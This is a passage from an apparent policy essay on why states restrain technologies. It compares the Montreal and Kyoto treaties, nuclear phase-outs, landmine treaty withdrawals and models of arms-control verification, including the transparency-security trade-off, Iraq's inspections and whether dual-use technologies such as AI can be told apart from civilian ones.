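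On these numbers, the United States gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them, so it had no reason to cheat on the Montreal Protocol. Kyoto doesn't fit the usual account either, in which all states would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, because the United States lost under it even if every country complied.

The figures support the argument about current benefit less than they seem to. Costs differ between the two treaties by a factor of about 15, but benefits differ by a factor of about 300. If the costs were swapped, Montreal's benefits would still far exceed its cost of $325 billion, and Kyoto's would still fall short of its cost of $21 billion. Kyoto did badly in this calculation because it would achieve so little. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, since it asked for modest cuts and set no limits for China, India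 or other developing countries. The value of fossil fuels probably still mattered indirectly, because it was a large part of why governments would not agree to anything stronger.

All of these estimates are uncertain. The EPA counted benefits through 2165, including more than five million avoided deaths from skin cancer. Sunstein, building on a Canadian study that stopped at 2060, puts the world's net gain at about $900 billion, a quarter of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. Estimates of Kyoto's cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Sunstein claims only that officials and senators had a rough sense of these magnitudes, which seems plausible.

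#### What the substitutes changed

CFCs became easier to give up in stages. On the simple version of the argument they should have been hard to restrain, because they were widely used and earned billions of dollars. But in the mid-1970s, American shoppers worried about skin cancer cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. The American ban of 1978 then reduced the country's production of CFC aerosols by nearly 95 percent at little cost, because spray cans can work without CFCs. In 1983 the United States began to press for an international ban on CFCs in sprays, like the one it already had. European producers, which had by then overtaken the Americans, resisted. So did the British government, which valued CFC exports and listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest makers.

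CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and air conditioning, which needed new chemicals. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told the Senate in the 1970s that the ozone theory was pure speculation. In 1986, after progress on substitutes, it supported an international limit. Sunstein admits that its motives remain unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, the company cared about its reputation, and American firms probably expected to beat foreign rivals in the new products. DuPont also warned that unless many countries joined, production would move to those that had not. With enough members, a treaty would create a market for the replacements. Imperial Chemical Industries later changed its position for much the same reason.

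A state under restraint therefore loses the technology's advantage over its best substitute, plus the cost of switching. That loss can shrink a great deal while the technology is still in use everywhere. Earlier restraint can also reduce it. In the United States, the spray-can ban gave companies a reason to look for alternatives and left them with less to defend.

Europe and the United States swapped sides between the two treaties, which suggests that cost mattered more than general attitudes to the environment. Many of Kyoto's targets also required little effort. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 emissions after economic collapse had already cut them by 30 percent. Germany agreed to cut its emissions by 8 percent, but they had already fallen 10 percent by 1997 because East German industry had closed.

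Sunstein's critics object to his method. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* argues that national totals are a poor guide to what politicians will do. Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein (2008), adds that the comparison plays down large differences between the two problems. Both objections have force. A loss of $325 billion that falls mainly on coal, oil and car companies will meet far more resistance than the same loss spread over every household. But this strengthens the point about organised opposition and does little to improve Kyoto's chances in the Senate.

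#### Why cheap substitutes have not been enough for fuels

Sunstein predicted that the United States would accept a climate treaty only if the perceived costs fell or the perceived benefits rose. Costs have since fallen a great deal. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) reproduces 2020 estimates from the investment bank Lazard, which put electricity from a new large solar plant in the United States at $29 to $42 per megawatt-hour, compared with $44 to $73 from gas and $65 to $159 from coal. These figures exclude the cost of supplying power when solar plants are idle at night, but the solar price is far lower than the negotiators at Kyoto would have expected. Even so, no treaty obliges states to phase out fossil fuels.

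One reason is that fuels provide more than electricity, and substitutes for their use in steelmaking, fertiliser and long flights are much less developed. Another is that the owners of the old product cannot easily become sellers of the new one. DuPont's chemists could make different chemicals, but oil reserves are no use for producing solar power. Saudi Arabia and Russia would lose most of the value of their reserves however cheap the alternatives became. Because the UN climate talks work by consensus, a few such states can block a text.

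At the 2023 climate talks in Dubai, governments agreed to call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", but set no dates or quantities. At the November 2025 talks in Belém, Brazil, more than 80 countries asked for a road map for the transition. Oil producers opposed it, and the final decision left it out. Brazil promised to draft one outside the formal negotiations, and Colombia and the Netherlands arranged a separate conference for willing countries in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026. By then, fewer than twenty governments had backed a campaign for a dedicated fossil fuel treaty. Most were small island states with little oil or coal to give up.

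### Nuclear power

Many countries have held back from nuclear power because of national politics and cost, not because of a treaty. People sometimes cite this as proof that the world can restrain a valuable technology, but the treaties on civil nuclear energy mostly promoted its use. The International Atomic Energy Agency's founding statute of 1956 gave the agency the task of spreading the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and six European states created Euratom in 1957 to build up a nuclear industry.

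AI Impacts, a research group that studies decisions about technology, compares four countries:

- France turned to nuclear power after the oil crisis of 1973, without a public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70 percent of its electricity from it.
- The United States kept its reactors but almost stopped building new ones. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, largely because regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes during construction.
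- Germany decided after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, in Japan, to close all its plants, and shut the last in April 2023.
- Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed its four plants by 1990. When a later government tried to bring it back, 94 percent of voters said no.

Germany is an exception to the idea that states do not give up technologies they already use. In 2010 it got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing about half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year in running costs and $1.8 billion a year in climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures saved about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk.

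The benefits Germany's nuclear plants were already providing did little to protect them from closure. Coal, gas and wind could replace them at a price the country could afford. The people who gained most were those who would otherwise have fallen ill from coal smoke, and nobody can identify them. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa notes that much of the benefit of nuclear power is of this kind, so no company or agency can easily capture it. The plants' opponents, by contrast, had been organising since a protest against a single planned plant at Wyhl in the 1970s, and had a political party.

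The American case is less clearly one of restraint. AI Impacts estimates that the country could save $16 billion a year by moving a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear power, but only if it could build reactors far more cheaply than it does now. It finds almost no direct saving compared with gas. Much of what looks like American restraint may be utilities choosing a cheaper fuel. Safety rules did help make reactors expensive, and Korzekwa adds that by building so few, the industry missed the chance to learn to build them cheaply. Holding back from a technology can therefore make the benefits a country is giving up look smaller.

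None of this shows that a treaty against nuclear power would have been possible. Germany could close its reactors without asking France to do the same, and a country that acts alone can reverse its decision without consulting others. Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025, after the loss of Russian gas had made reactors look valuable again.

### When there is little to lose

If current benefits are a main obstacle to restraint, technologies that provide hardly any should be easy to restrain. Three cases test this prediction, and only two of them produced a treaty.

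In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up the biological weapons it had been developing since the Second World War and destroy its existing stocks. Officials doubted that they would ever use them. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread beyond their intended targets, and the United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Advisers also pointed out that germ weapons are cheap, so poorer states might learn from an American programme how to threaten a superpower. Three years later states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention.

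The United States gave up biological weapons that probably worked but that it did not need, given the rest of its arsenal. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people across very large areas. The Soviet Union judged the same technology differently. It joined the convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly expanded its programme. Watts writes that biological weapons never seemed to offer enough military advantage to count as effective, which fits the American decision much better than the Soviet one.

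Antarctic minerals were only a potential benefit. Nobody had mined there commercially, and the ice, distance and weather made it unlikely that anyone soon would. Even so, governments spent six years negotiating rules under which mining could go ahead, and finished a convention in 1988. Australia and France refused to ratify it the following year, after two oil spills, one of them off the Antarctic Peninsula, had shown the damage an accident could do in cold water. In October 1991 states instead signed a protocol in Madrid that bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

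The United States held up the agreement to ban mining in Antarctica until it included a way out. From 2048, any of the states that govern Antarctica may call a conference to review the ban. If the conference agrees on a change and that change has not taken effect within three years, a state may withdraw. Governments gave up the benefits of mining fairly readily because those benefits were so distant, but they kept the option of pursuing them later. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a dollar fifty years from now is worth less than nine cents today.

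Solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet with reflective particles, has no dedicated treaty, even though no state uses it at scale and so nobody has a current benefit to defend. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding decision against large-scale climate engineering. Attempts to pass a resolution on the subject at the UN Environment Assembly failed in 2019 and 2024.

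AI Impacts puts the possible benefits of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, assuming that it works roughly as hoped, which nobody has shown. Climate scientists long treated the subject as taboo, and advocacy groups stopped several small experiments. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates the proposal to 1974 and the end of the taboo to 2006, after which the number of scientific papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Governments have not had to restrain geoengineering because researchers were already holding back. The states that might want it also disagree about how much cooling they would like, and where, so they have no obvious common position to put into a treaty.

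No state benefits from this technology yet, but delay could make an agreement harder, because a world that had come to rely on the particles could not safely give them up. Yahav and colleagues, who consider deployment premature, point out that cooling the planet this way would require fresh particles for decades. If the supply stopped suddenly, they note, the warming that the particles had masked would return within one to three years.

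### When a weapon becomes useful again

The campaign against landmines directly disputed their military usefulness. A 1996 ICRC study, written with the help of military officers, argued that anti-personnel mines had seldom been decisive in past wars. Watts observes that later campaigns have learned from this and now gather evidence that a weapon does not work well, alongside evidence of the harm it does.

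In the 1990s most governments had little reason to disagree. Those that did behaved much as Royse would have expected. The United States asked for an exception for the mines that protected South Korea, and stayed out when the other negotiators refused. Finland, which planned to use mines to defend its roughly 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, joined only in 2012. It then destroyed about a million mines.

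Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led some of Russia's neighbours to reconsider the mine ban. In the summer of 2023, dense Russian minefields did much to stop a Ukrainian counter-offensive backed by Western tanks and training. Russia had never joined the ban, so these neighbours were forgoing a weapon that their most likely enemy had in large numbers and was using effectively. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving, saying that the threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland followed within weeks, and its parliament approved the exit by 157 votes to 18. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, and those of Finland and Poland early in 2026.

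The treaty's terms gave them a reason to leave early. A member must give six months' notice to withdraw, and if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. A state that wants to use mines in a future war therefore has to leave in peacetime.

These five countries had no mines in use when they left, having destroyed their stocks years before. They left because very recent evidence from nearby suggested that mines would be useful to them. Expected usefulness doesn't fully explain who left, though, because Norway also borders Russia and its government decided in 2025 to stay in, arguing that the ban was worth keeping for its own sake. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, so staying in may have been less of a disadvantage for Norway than it would have been for Finland.

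### Benefits that nobody has yet

The landmine withdrawals suggest that an expected benefit can block restraint as firmly as a current one, which is an objection to the whole argument. The clearest example is the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to a deal to eliminate all their nuclear weapons. Gorbachev insisted that the United States keep its Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement because of a shield that did not exist. The United States later abandoned the main space-based designs, several of which Maas includes among the technologies that states chose not to pursue.

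Bombing from the air is another example. By the time states renewed the balloon ban in 1907, aircraft had begun to look promising, and Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia did not ratify the renewal. In each of these cases, at least one powerful state thought the benefit was both large and fairly close. Distinguishing current from prospective benefits is useful mainly because current benefits are certain and have organised defenders. A government and its armed forces will defend a future weapon in the same way if they are confident enough about it.

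High expectations can also frighten states into supporting restraint, as happened to Britain with the balloon ban. Russia called the Hague conference of 1899 partly because it could not easily afford the quick-firing field guns its rivals were buying. A leading power may similarly fear a technology that would cancel its lead. The introduction to *Aerial Bombardment*, written by a US Navy captain, describes how the British government paid the American inventor Robert Fulton to develop submarine warfare, and watched him blow up a ship in a trial in October 1805. Earl St Vincent, a senior admiral, thought the prime minister was a fool to encourage a kind of war that a country in command of the seas did not want. Days after the trial, victory at Trafalgar secured that command, and Fulton received no more money. A century later, after German submarines had nearly cut off its supplies, Britain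 tried to have submarines outlawed.

Fear of this kind leads states to negotiate, but the outcome depends on those that expect to gain. During the drafting of the 1923 air rules, the Netherlands and Japan wanted to ban all bombing of towns away from the battlefield, and Italy proposed that aircraft hold off whenever civilians might be hurt. Royse could only guess at their motives, but noted that their cities all lay within easy reach of a neighbour's bombers. The three states got much of what they wanted into the text, including a rule against attacking military targets where this would mean bombing civilians indiscriminately. Royse thought that strict application of this rule would have ended most bombing behind the front, but no power ratified the text.

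## Can cheating be detected without exposing military secrets?

Even when two states would both gain from restraint, each needs to know that the other is complying. In the simple game described earlier, cheating became more attractive the longer it went undetected. The obvious remedy is more verification, which includes any means of checking compliance, from satellites and spies to on-site inspectors. Inspectors cost little compared with armies, but governments have often refused to let them in.

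In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this refusal to the other things inspectors learn. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also sees its layout, the strength of its defences and its other equipment, all of which would help an attacker. An agreement has to reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state easier to attack. They call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off. If it is severe enough, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the two states keep arming.

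### Deals without inspectors

In their model, State B could build a new weapon and State A wants to prevent this. Each period, say a year, the two states divide something worth 1 in total, such as territory or influence. A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, which could mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B can spend money trying to build the weapon. If it succeeds, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may or may not notice the attempt, and B can try again the next year.

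Under a deal, A gives B a larger share and B does not try to build the weapon. When A relies only on what it can observe from outside, such a deal can hold if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

- δ is the *d* of the earlier game, the weight a state gives to next year's payoff.
- λ is the chance that a year's attempt to build the weapon succeeds.
- τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
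- S is the surplus, the total value that the two states save by having a deal instead of fighting or racing.
- k is what a year's attempt costs B.
- W is what B can expect, over all future years, once it has the weapon.
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends.

The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is its average gain from a year of cheating. S is the largest reward A can offer for compliance, because A would do better without a deal if it gave away more. B loses the reward if the weapon works, because A then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

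Suppose δ is 0.95, which makes all future years together worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. War would leave A with 12 and B with 4 and destroy the other 4, so S is 4. With the weapon, B could expect 16, so W − V is 12. A year's attempt reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 0.1 chance of success. The right side is then −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 12 = 1.04. If A has a 0.1 chance of detecting an attempt, the left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) × 4 = 0.72, and the deal fails. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the left side is 1.41, and the deal holds. The break-even chance of detection is about 0.19, so A can miss four out of five attempts and still deter B.

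The break-even point depends heavily on the technology. If B could build the weapon twice as fast (λ = 0.2), A would need a detection chance of about 0.47. τ is lower for weapons that are small or look like something civilian. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar power.

### How inspections can sink a deal

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in. This raises τ, but it may also raise what A could expect from a war and lower what B could expect. The first condition still applies, with S and V recalculated for a war in which A knows more. A deal with inspections must also meet a second condition:

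1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here X is what A can expect if it attacks while B is open to inspection, and V₀ is what B can expect without a deal (4 in the example). The condition compares what each side could get by breaking the deal openly. A could use what the inspectors had learned and attack next year. B could expel the inspectors and start building the weapon, which would cost k now and might fail. The 1 is the current year's payoff, which the two states have already divided before B can do this. The right side is everything there is to share, 20 in the example. If what the two states could get by breaking the deal adds up to more than that, no division can satisfy both.

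With the numbers above, the second condition fails once X exceeds about 14.9. The table is based on the assumption that more intrusive inspections also help A more in a war.

| Inspections | Chance of detection | A's value from war | B's value from war | B's expected loss against its gain from secret cheating | Combined alternatives (limit 20) | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
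| None | 0.1 | 12 | 4 | 0.72 against 1.04 | 17.2 | No |
| Light | 0.2 | 13 | 3.5 | 0.93 against 1.09 | 18.2 | No |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 14 | 3 | 1.57 against 1.14 | 19.1 | Yes |
| Intrusive | 0.9 | 15.5 | 2 | 2.16 against 1.23 | 20.6 | No |

Intrusive inspections would catch nine in ten attempts to cheat, but the deal fails because A would rather attack than keep it. B foresees this and refuses to let the inspectors in. Light inspections fail because what the inspectors learn would help A in a war, which leaves less surplus to reward B. A detection chance of 0.2 would be enough if the inspectors learned nothing else, but the smaller surplus raises the break-even chance to about 0.25. If A's military advantage grew faster than in this table, no level of inspection would work.

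The model also implies that if inspections revealed no military secrets, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman conclude that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because states could always inspect more. This conclusion depends on A being able to respond before B finishes the weapon, which they assume by making each period short. In the example, if B had more than about a one in three chance of finishing within a single period, even certain detection would not deter it. Fear of cheating can therefore still prevent a deal on a weapon that a state can assemble faster than its rivals can respond.

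The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Inspectors must visit more places, more often, for a weapon that many small workshops can make quickly than for one that needs a few large plants. The severity also depends on what else is at those places and how much outsiders already know. Inspectors will learn little new at a privately owned factory in a country with a free press, but at a military plant in a closed dictatorship they may learn about the army's other weapons, the state of the economy and which officers are discontented.

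### Iraq after 1991

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), was to check that Iraq complied, with the International Atomic Energy Agency handling the nuclear part. Outside monitoring was inadequate because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it kept most of its biological programme secret until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

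Investigators learned after the American invasion of 2003 that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and had no such weapons left. Yet it had kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research in captured Iraqi records, point out that nearly all the obstruction took place at sites connected with Saddam's safety. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Organisation was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was meanwhile supporting attempts to overthrow the regime, and in recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

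Iraq had reason to worry that inspections would be used for spying. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that in 1996 American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that the inspectors were spies or had helped spies, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). However, CBS News reported that American officials acknowledged learning valuable things about Iraq as a by-product of working with UNSCOM, though they denied using intelligence gathered in support of UNSCOM to pursue regime change.

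In December 1998, after Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed the country for 70 hours. The targets included the security forces and presidential palaces but no suspected chemical or biological factories, which the US defence secretary said they had avoided to spare civilians. Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* explains that the institutions that protected the weapons programmes also protected the regime, so an attack on one was easily an attack on the other. For the same reason, inspectors investigating how Iraq protected its weapons programmes could easily end up investigating how it protected the regime.

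Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but its case shows how hard it is to stay neutral when inspectors depend on one side for equipment and intelligence.

The inspectors had largely disarmed Iraq, but The Foreign Service Journal (2010) observes that nobody outside the country was convinced. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. A 2006 CIA review, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained, faulted the agency's analysts for failing to look at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism".

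Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is harder to accept. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, explains Iraq's behaviour differently. Iraq's leaders doubted that admitting more about past programmes would get the sanctions lifted, though they knew continued denial would not. They also struggled to make subordinates carry out orders. Both accounts can be partly right, but if disclosure brought no reward, safer inspections might not have been enough. Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely.

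### Why battleships needed no inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the battleships that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could each have. It did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, where spies and journalists could see it. A French delegate remarked that it was rather difficult to lay a keel without the world knowing. Small breaches could escape notice, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. But the British Admiralty judged that others would readily notice any large excess, and a slightly overweight ship would not change the balance of power. In terms of the model, λ was low and τ was high.

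The limits on battleships held for more than a decade. They ended after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which it did legally and publicly. Easy detection removed one obstacle to restraint, but the limits still depended on Japan's willingness to accept them.

The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. Reservists and civilian aircraft factories could switch to military work quickly, so outside observation revealed too little. Inspections could have helped, and both Britain and France thought that Allied inspections in Germany after the First World War had been effective. But Britain did not want inspectors at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. American officials feared that inspections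 would reveal too much to the Japanese about the defences of the Philippines.

The American worry fits the theory well, the British one less so. In the model, the danger is that an inspecting state will use what it learns to attack. Britain was at least as worried about what inspections would show France, its partner under the Locarno treaty of 1925, which obliged Britain to help if Germany attacked. The French would have seen that Britain could do little to keep that promise. Secrecy therefore protected Britain's reputation as well as its forces, and the model does not include allies.

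In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report that the conference records and internal British and American papers give little support to another explanation for the pattern, that governments limited offensive weapons and spared defensive ones. Delegates never agreed on which weapons were offensive, and each state tended to describe the weapons it relied on as defensive.

### Inspection disputes in the Cold War

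In 1951 the CIA studied what would happen if the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to count and check each other's forces. It found that more thorough inspections would leave Moscow less room to hide anything but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". The agency also estimated, subject by subject, which side would learn more. In atomic research the Soviet Union would "gain heavily". On general matters such as economic conditions and the quality of equipment, the United States would gain more, because it knew so little about Soviet society.

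For most of the next three decades, Washington asked for inspections and Moscow refused them. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's proposal that each country let the other fly over its territory, calling it spying. In 1959 it told the United Nations that disarmament needed inspectors but that their findings could harm a country's security until disarmament was complete. It accepted inspections in Antarctica the same year, which suggests that it objected to what inspectors might see on Soviet soil, not to inspections in general.

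American governments were less enthusiastic in private. In a 1984 debate over a chemical weapons treaty, the Defense Secretary's office supported open access to all military and government sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies opposed it, saying the United States should not propose what it could not accept itself. In 1991, according to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, Washington opposed stronger checks under the Biological Weapons Convention, mainly to protect its biodefence programme.

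Two attempts to cap missile numbers offer a closer comparison. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing missiles and bombers at their existing levels, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately concluded that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American plants either. In 1972 the two countries agreed to SALT I, which was similar but relied on satellites instead of inspectors. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside them, so the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to better satellites.

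The choice of launchers is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory, since the treaty's wording followed what the satellites could see. The timing is weaker evidence. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, though less well. Coe and Vaynman also note that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers, and by 1972 it had largely caught up. Either the better satellites or the Soviet buildup could have made a deal possible.

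The Soviet Union accepted inspectors on its territory in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States had earlier demanded access "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the demand after American officials realised how much it would expose at home. Critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a cereal factory.

### Domestic politics and the pursuit of advantage

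During the Cold War, American hawks demanded stricter checks on treaties than doves thought necessary. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to disagreement about how likely the Soviets were to cheat and how much it would matter. If inspections had been harmless, negotiators could have adopted whatever checks the most suspicious senators wanted, so domestic politics alone does not explain the shortage of agreements, though many accounts blame it.

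This is a good reply to sincere critics. But some may demand strict inspections because they expect the other side to refuse. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would reject them and look worse for it.

Soviet behaviour in the 1980s can be read both ways. Soviet leaders came to think that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and disorganisation. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later described the resistance as basically an effort to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new judgement that inspections posed little military risk. But it was also a victory for politicians over generals who did not want to be embarrassed, which is domestic politics in the ordinary sense.

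A second rival explanation is that states use arms control to gain a military advantage. John Maurer argues that the United States preferred limits on the weapons in which the Soviet Union was stronger, and other historians stress that the United States wanted nuclear superiority. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. If both sides expect an arms race to end with one of them ahead by three to two, they could agree on that ratio now and save the money they would have spent on the race.

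A deal requires both sides to expect the same ratio and be willing to settle for it. The model assumes they do, because its results depend only on whether there is a surplus, not on how the states divide it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the technical problems of checking a bargain matter only once adversaries are open to one, and that today's great powers are not. Leaders see little danger in having no agreement. They also fear that a government that seems eager to negotiate will have to make concessions elsewhere, for example over Ukraine, in return for arms control.

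The evidence makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it, and a government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can give protecting secrets as a respectable reason for refusing it. Confidential papers such as the CIA study of 1951 are stronger evidence, because the people writing them had less reason to pretend, but most of them come from the American and British side. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but it is unknown how much of that money safer inspections would have saved.

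The trade-off does explain better than the other theories why rivals who could agree on battleships and missile silos could not agree on aircraft or soldiers. If they had been generally unwilling to bargain, they would not have agreed on battleships or silos either.

### Do better sensors help?

Satellites made SALT I possible without inspectors. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether newer sensors make further agreements easier depends on how states use them. A sensor that works from outside a country's borders usually helps, because its owner would be spying with it anyway, so using it to check a treaty exposes nothing new. A sensor that the inspected state must allow onto its territory helps only if that state can be sure what the sensor records.

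Vaynman calls this second property demonstrable control. Hosts can decide where a human inspector goes and for how long, but they cannot stop the inspector from looking around, or from remembering what they saw after their notes are confiscated. Hosts can point a fixed camera at one door and set it to a low resolution. But with a more advanced device, the inspecting state may have to explain how it works to prove that it collects nothing else, and the explanation could give away military secrets.

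Small commercial satellites meet these standards best. By April 2021 there were nearly 1,000 working satellites of ten kilograms or less, and companies and universities owned about 80 percent of them. They watch more places more often than a few large spy satellites. They also help with enforcement. A government that discovers a violation by secret means may be unable to prove it without revealing those means, but it can show a commercial photograph to anyone. But a state that knows what satellites can see also knows what to hide. In 1979 American officials worried that Moscow had obtained secret details of their satellites and would use them to evade SALT II, the successor agreement.

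Drones can take sharper pictures than satellites and stay over one place for longer. But they need permission to enter another country's airspace, and they can leave the agreed route to photograph something else. Even crewed flights with agreed sensors have caused suspicion. In 2020, the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed such flights, after critics complained that Russia was using them to study American infrastructure.

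Artificial intelligence can search far more satellite images than human analysts can, which makes it easier to check treaty compliance from outside. Vaynman nevertheless expected in 2021 that AI would, overall, make agreements less likely. Governments guard their algorithms closely, so they cannot easily prove to others what a system does with the data. An inspected state used to have a fair idea of which details were harmless to show, but it can be much less sure when software may combine them with thousands of others. States can also use AI to fake satellite images or to disguise equipment so that an opponent's software misidentifies it. Image recognition often failed in strange ways when Vaynman wrote. Better systems make that weakness less important, but they also make it more reasonable to fear what software might infer from a few seemingly harmless details.

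Vaynman suggests that rivals could develop inspection tools together from the start, so that both know exactly what the tools can record. American and Soviet scientists cooperated on such work even in tense periods of the Cold War. Without such cooperation, Vaynman expects inspectors to keep relying on ordinary cameras and their own eyes, because governments already know how much these can reveal.

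## Can military use be told apart from civilian use?

Cheating is harder to detect when a weapon resembles something peaceful. A missile silo is easy to recognize in a satellite photograph, but a photograph of a chemical plant does not show whether it makes pesticide or nerve gas. For this reason, people often describe dual-use technologies as especially hard to control.

Calling a technology "dual-use" says very little about whether a treaty can restrain it, because nearly every weapon has a civilian relative. Warships resemble cargo ships in some ways, artillery is useful for setting off avalanches safely, and companies move cash in armoured vehicles. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. If both successful and failed attempts at arms control involve dual-use technology, dual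 use cannot explain why their outcomes differ. Vaynman and Volpe propose two more specific properties, distinguishability and integration.

### Distinguishability and integration

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell the military use of a technology from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe rate it as high or low on the basis of four attributes:

- Physical properties: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that no merchant ship carries, while many deadly microbes are invisible and also have peaceful uses.
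- Development: the military and civilian versions may need different equipment and methods, or come off the same production line.
- Doctrine and deployment: armed forces may keep and use the technology in ways that civilians do not.
- Speed of conversion: the longer it takes to turn the civilian version into a weapon, the more time others have to notice.

When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need more information to be sure that nobody is cheating. Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War had orders to separate general machinery from machinery for making weapons. Many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both civilian and military goods, and one firm made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors had to keep returning without warning. Germany accepted these visits because it had lost the war, but few other states would accept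 them.

Integration is how widely a state uses a technology across its armed forces and economy. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian integration separately, based on the technology's range of uses and the cost of each extra unit, since cheap technologies spread. Integration affects how much an inspector learns by accident. If an army uses the same engine in many kinds of drone, an inspector who checks one kind also learns about the others. Widely used equipment also tends to be near other equipment, which the inspector may see. Even a visit to a civilian factory can reveal trade secrets or how many weapons the country could build in a war.

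In the model from the previous section, low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, and high integration increases what an attacker gains from each level of inspection. States can often work around one of these problems, but the two together may leave no level of inspection that both sides would accept. This gives four predictions.

| | Niche technology | Widespread technology |
|---|---|---|
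| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: states can check compliance in several ways and risk few secrets | Modest prospects: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them, usually over a narrow range of activities | Worst prospects: states need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them |

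Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone", and they expect artificial intelligence to fall into it.

### What the record shows

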